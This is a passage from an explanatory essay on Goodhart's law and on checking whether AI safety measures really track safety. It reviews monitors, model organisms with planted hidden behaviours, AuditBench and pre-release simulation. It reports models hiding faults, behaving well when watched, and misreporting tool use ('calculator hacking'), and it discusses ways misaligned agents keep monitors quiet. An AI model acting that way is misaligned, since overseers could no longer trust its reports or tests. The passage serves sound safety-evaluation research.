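The improvement is smaller if the proxies share their errors. If the discrepancies have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, 62% of the gain is real with four proxies, and adding more can't raise that share above two thirds. Four embedding models would probably share errors, since they all tend to place a sentence close to its negation. The shop would gain more by combining one similarity score with a check of the payment records.

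Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that using several reward models together can reduce over-optimisation. Neth accepts that this helps, but points out that a set of proxies can still leave out something nobody can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that maximising any combination of proxies that leaves out a feature will still drive that feature to its minimum if it competes with the included features for the same resources.

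### Changing the proxy

If any fixed proxy eventually fails, people could replace it before it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under strong assumptions, repeatedly updating the proxy can converge on the best feasible state. At each update, their method calculates how much true value each feature would add per unit of resources, then builds a proxy from the features that would add the most and the least. Optimisation then shifts resources from the least valuable feature to the most valuable one while everything else stays constant.

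Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every feature and its effect on the true value, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on Compactness. A more modest version is still sensible, in which the shop starts scoring the order checks when it notices that the agent has become good at the approved wording and careless about orders. The shop then has to notice the next neglected feature too.

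### Stopping early

In the example with 20 units of resources, a shop that starts from (3, 3) and stops at x = 3.58 gets a true value of 6.58, almost the best possible. Neth describes a similar strategy, in which people optimize the proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge than changing the proxy by formula, because people only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling.

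Even that can be hard to know. The effects may come late, as in Pandey's ranking system, where optimisation continued for several more weeks before anyone noticed. Other causes can also hide them. If refund complaints rise in January, the cause may be the agent or the number of presents being returned. The strategy also can't prevent a loss that begins with the first step.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can determine in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, because that depends on the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, which people usually can't describe mathematically. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, since optimising without one could lead to an irreversible loss of control. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. This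 claim goes further than the theorems, which yield mild or severe results depending on assumptions that nobody has checked for these systems.

Not knowing the point in advance matters less if people can recognise it when they reach it and still turn back. With the refund agent, they usually can. The shop can raise the similarity score in small steps, have staff check a fresh sample of orders after each step, and restore the previous version if the error rate goes up. Neth notes that with more capable systems, stopping early also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

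## What would show that a proxy tracks safety

When staff check a sample of orders to see whether a rising similarity score is doing harm, they assume that their check tracks what the shop cares about. People who use any measure to judge an AI system make a similar assumption, and they need evidence for it.

### How much a quiet monitor tells an assessor

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an agent is aligned, and a monitor then raises no alarm during a month's trial. By Bayes's rule, the effect on the assessor's confidence depends on the likelihood ratio: the chance of a quiet month if the agent is aligned, divided by the chance of one if it is misaligned. If the monitor stays quiet for 99% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned ones, then

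odds after = (80 ÷ 20) × (99 ÷ 60) = 4 × 1.65 = 6.6

Odds of 6.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 87%. The table shows how this probability changes with the share of misaligned agents that keep the monitor quiet. In every case, the monitor stays quiet for 99% of aligned agents.

| Misaligned agents that keep the monitor quiet | Confidence after a quiet month | Confidence after an alarm |
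|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.5% | 4% |
| 60% | 87% | 9% |
| 98% | 80.2% | 67% |

In the last row, a month without alarms provides almost no evidence of alignment. In the middle row, an alarm is much stronger evidence of misalignment than a month without alarms is of alignment, because aligned agents hardly ever trigger alarms. The figure in the left-hand column is the hard one to measure because it requires misaligned agents, including some that behave well when watched.

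Repeating the trial usually adds little evidence, because a misaligned agent tends to keep the monitor quiet for a reason that still applies the next month. An agent that refuses valid claims in approved wording in March will probably do the same in April. If the same agents pass every time, the assessor's confidence is still 87% after ten quiet months. It would rise to 99.8% if the months were independent, because each would multiply the odds by 1.65.

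A different test can add much more if it catches many of the misaligned agents that passed the similarity monitor. If a check of payment records catches nine in ten of them, and again clears 99% of aligned agents, passing both tests raises the assessor's confidence to 98.5%.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had a similar problem. They can't directly observe how prone to anxiety a person is, so they can't compare an anxiety test with the truth. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to assess a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. The evidence comes from a network of predictions about how that property relates to things people can observe.

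In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45), which supports anxiety. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and career plans, but they have almost no correlation with either.

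A test's validity is a matter of degree. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a task that does require creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share due to creativity is 0.60², or 36%. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Cronbach and Meehl think that researchers should report limits like these rather than simply declare a test valid. They write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

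A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. People accepted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. A measure of alignment might also start out by matching staff judgements and later be used to correct them, but nobody yet has a theory of alignment that could explain why the measure was more reliable.

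Every score also depends partly on the method that produced it. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) therefore recommends measuring several properties, each by several methods. Different measures of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different properties should differ (discriminant validity). In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected the classmates' general opinion of a child more than the child's manners.

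Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different methods validity. If the shop adds a second embedding model, it mostly tests the reliability of its similarity score. To test validity, the shop could measure both the correctness and the friendliness of replies, each by embedding similarity and by staff review. If the similarity scores for correctness and friendliness correlate at 0.7, but the similarity score for correctness correlates at only 0.2 with staff ratings of correctness, that score mainly measures wording.

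### Safety or general ability

Discriminant validity is particularly important for safety measures, because more capable models do better on most tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighting that captured most of the differences between the models. They then calculated how closely the models' rankings on this score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

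Two common alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore improve an "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such an improvement as progress on safety.

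A good safety measure may still correlate somewhat with capability. If alignment means task reliability, a more capable refund agent probably is better aligned, since it makes fewer mistakes. The correlation is a bigger problem for claims about an agent's aims, because a capable agent with bad aims could score well too. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since even coin tosses have no correlation with capability.

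Many benchmark developers don't check validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used contested definitions. Alignment benchmarks often did so for terms such as "harmlessness". Psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

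### Tests with known answers

A laboratory can check a drug test by adding the drug to some samples and seeing whether the test finds it. Similarly, AI researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and then try to detect it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers plant faults because they may not know for certain whether a model has a natural one, and because other influences on its behaviour are hard to control. With planted faults, they can estimate how often a misaligned system passes a test.

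*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI investigator can find hidden behaviours in 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When it could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which uses another model to write many texts for the tested model to continue.

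Results varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the investigator found up to 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. The tool helped much less with behaviours learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the more effective training against confessing. Results also depended on the kind of behaviour. By chatting, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who used both methods would probably do better than one who used either method twice.

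Unlike a real auditor, the investigator also had the advantage of ten guesses and advance notice that there was a behaviour to find. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often it would flag a model that had none. Without that false positive rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Monitoring internal states during training

One recent experiment does report both kinds of error. Its subject is emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect it in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their monitor works like this:

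1. Before training, it records the model's internal states under instructions that express a trait, such as honesty, and under instructions that contradict it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that trait. The monitor uses seven traits, including harmlessness and power-seeking.
2. Every ten training steps, it runs 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average internal state has moved along each direction.
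3. A statistical model uses these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

The researchers fitted the statistical model on four sets of training data and tested it on three others. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded answers to determine which saved versions of a model exceeded 6%. The monitor missed four of 217 dangerous versions and raised false alarms on five of 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. When the researchers replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous versions, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. This is good discriminant evidence because it shows that the choice of traits matters.

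However, a monitor could do fairly well in the main test by detecting which kind of text a model was learning from. The 12 training runs that never became dangerous all used lists of numbers, while the other 24 used bad advice. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran another test in which models learned either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless training moved the internal states 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor still made few errors.

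The table shows what a quiet reading would be worth to someone who was 80% confident beforehand that a version was safe.

| Test | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms | Confidence after a quiet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, same models and training method | 1.8% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| Matched sports advice | 6.2% | 0.9% | 98.5% |
| Training that changes all the model's weights, not a small add-on | About 22% | At most 2.6% | About 95% |
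| A larger model, Qwen 14B, without recalibration | 100% | | No more than 80% |

A monitor that works very well in one setting can therefore be useless in another. Recalibrating it for Qwen 14B cut the misses to 16.4%, but recalibration didn't solve the problem when training started from an already misaligned model. The researchers also didn't test deliberately hidden faults or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could give misaligned answers to one question in 20 and still count as "safe" here.

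The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same point in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main practical benefit is letting developers reserve expensive behavioural tests for the versions it flags.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. It compared their internal states with those of the original models on the first few words of random web pages. The differences often revealed the subject of the training. For a model taught false facts about baking cakes, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad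 purpose of the training as one that could only ask questions. A fault acquired during long and varied training may leave no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the planted material less well.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find, because the training may damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained some of them to answer only "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of these models to explain a decision, it gave no reason. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 such models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more a simple tool for reading internal states tended to improve at revealing the rule.

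*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small model using several training recipes. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the resulting models, the same tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool's success rate on planted faults can therefore overstate or understate its success on natural ones, depending on the training recipe and the tool. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model has kept its general abilities and that its reasoning and internal states look normal. Partly blending its weights back towards the original model's helps the model meet these conditions.

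### Should auditing aim at a score?

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes that researchers who build auditing tools try to raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of test models. Researchers in other branches of machine learning have metrics like this to improve. Marks thinks alignment research suffers without one, because people can't tell which approaches are working.

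Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagrees. Ngo thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising someone else's proxy. Ngo also argues that the most important discoveries are the hardest to judge by whether they solve problems chosen in advance. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory.

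In reply, Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but is defending one particular metric and wants to hear what is wrong with it. Marks adds that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to show that an insight is real. The physicists who built the atomic bomb convinced people this way.

Ngo's objection seems strongest if many researchers tune their tools on the same few dozen models, as Goodhart's law describes. It is weaker if they use planted faults only as an occasional check and hold some test models back. The more specific answer to Marks's question may be that the test models aren't good enough yet. One participant in the discussion worries that these models differ too much from the most dangerous cases, because current models are bad at hiding their aims and ordinary questioning often exposes them. Fabien Roger, another participant, considers building good test models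 the hardest and most important part of the work. Marks estimates that one early model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

### Predicting behaviour before release

Developers can also test a measure by using it to predict how a model will behave in real use, with no planted faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Graders based on GPT-5 then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast for that misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same graders labelled its real conversations. The study covers about 1.3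 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and much of that difference persists from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the last of the four releases, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model gives about 0.87.

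Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in seven. Three of the existing tests' six errors concerned extremism, where the tests had produced no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

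The simulation's biggest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

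They had also registered three hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's real conversations. The main one was that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming they wouldn't change, but the results didn't support it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those, so it may be most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

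Williams and colleagues also hypothesized that the simulation would predict rates better than the existing tests. The final analysis supports this (p = 0.047), but they don't count it as confirmation because they corrected errors after seeing the outcomes. Their last hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about three replies in 100,000, and their audit found none.

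Calculator hacking is also a natural fault, one that appeared in GPT-5.1 without anyone planting it. The researchers found afterwards that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but detecting one fairly common fault is weak evidence that the method would detect rare ones.

A more basic limitation is that the same automated graders scored the predictions and the outcomes. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 400 of 100,000 replies, and the graders detect half of the lies. If the simulation and the real conversations both show 200, the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The study validates forecasts of the rate the graders report. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two measurements share a method, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. OpenAI had validated the graders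 separately in earlier work, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent.

The shop could run a new version of its refund agent on last month's messages in the same way. It would also need to simulate the order database and the payment system, so that the new version doesn't pay out real money. In a test with OpenAI's coding agent, one language model simulated the agent's tools, and a second model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the first model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses.

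### Kinds of evidence in order of strength

The table lists kinds of evidence that a measure tracks safety, from weakest to strongest. The order is rough, since a careful test with planted faults is stronger evidence than a careless forecast.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The measure looks relevant | Very little | It measures something else |
| Repeated or similar measurements agree | Large random errors | They all make the same mistake |
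| Very different measures agree with it, and its correlation with capability is low | It only reflects its own method or general ability | It misses rare or hidden faults |
| It detects new planted faults and stays quiet on matched harmless cases | It is blind to those kinds of fault | Natural faults look different |
| It predicts behaviour in real use, and an independent check confirms the result | It fails under present conditions | Conditions change, or a fault escapes both checks |
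| It still does all this after people have optimised for it and tried to fool it | The gaming that they tried | A more capable system finds another way |

The last row matters because the others can stop being true under optimisation pressure. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same issue with coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test passes this check, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of ability. Developers can likewise train a model to score higher and then see whether a held-out measure also improves. Issues in Science and Technology suggests giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. One warning sign is that benchmark scores rise while results in practice don't.

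A misaligned system might still pass every one of these checks. Good evidence makes this less likely and so increases the likelihood ratio, but the ratio stays finite.

### Assessing the refund agent's similarity score

The shop can go through the table row by row. The score looks relevant because the approved replies are correct, and a reply that resembles them should be correct too. A second embedding model gives nearly the same scores, but it also places sentences close to their negations.

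As an independent measure, staff check 1,000 random replies against the order records. Suppose they find 980 good replies, of which 970 passed the monitor, and 20 bad ones, of which 19 passed. About 99% of the good replies passed, but so did 95% of the bad ones, so a pass is very weak evidence that a reply is good. The monitor caught one of the 20 bad replies, but 20 are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

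The staff therefore plant faults in a test copy of the system, 50 of each kind, and add 50 harmless replies for comparison. They might get these results:

| Test case | Alarms out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The agent answers with delivery times | 49 |
| "Not" added to a correct reply | 2 |
| "30 days" changed to "14 days" | 1 |
| Correct reply, but the agent never sends the money | 0 |
| Correct reply in friendlier words | 14 |

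The monitor is good at detecting off-topic replies. Only 2% of them pass, compared with 99% of ordinary good replies. If one reply in 1,000 is off-topic, then about one in 50,000 of the replies that pass is off-topic. The monitor is much worse at detecting false refusals, and it raises more alarms about friendly, correct replies than about wrong ones. It can't detect missing payments with any threshold or embedding model, because its only input is the text of the reply.

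The score might also fail to predict errors, because it stays high when the returns policy changes and nobody updates the approved replies. The shop could test whether the score remains reliable under optimization by training a copy of the agent to raise it. If the average rises from 0.94 to 0.98 but staff still find errors in 2% of replies, the training has improved only the wording.

With results like these, the shop can keep the monitor as an alarm for off-topic replies and label it "similarity to approved wording" on the dashboard. For refunds, the shop needs a program that compares payments with orders, and staff should test that program with planted errors too. The monitor's score is almost no evidence that the agent is aligned. An agent that promises refunds in the approved wording and never pays them would set off the monitor about as often as an honest one, so someone who is 80%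 confident that the agent isn't doing this should still be about 80% confident after a month without alarms.
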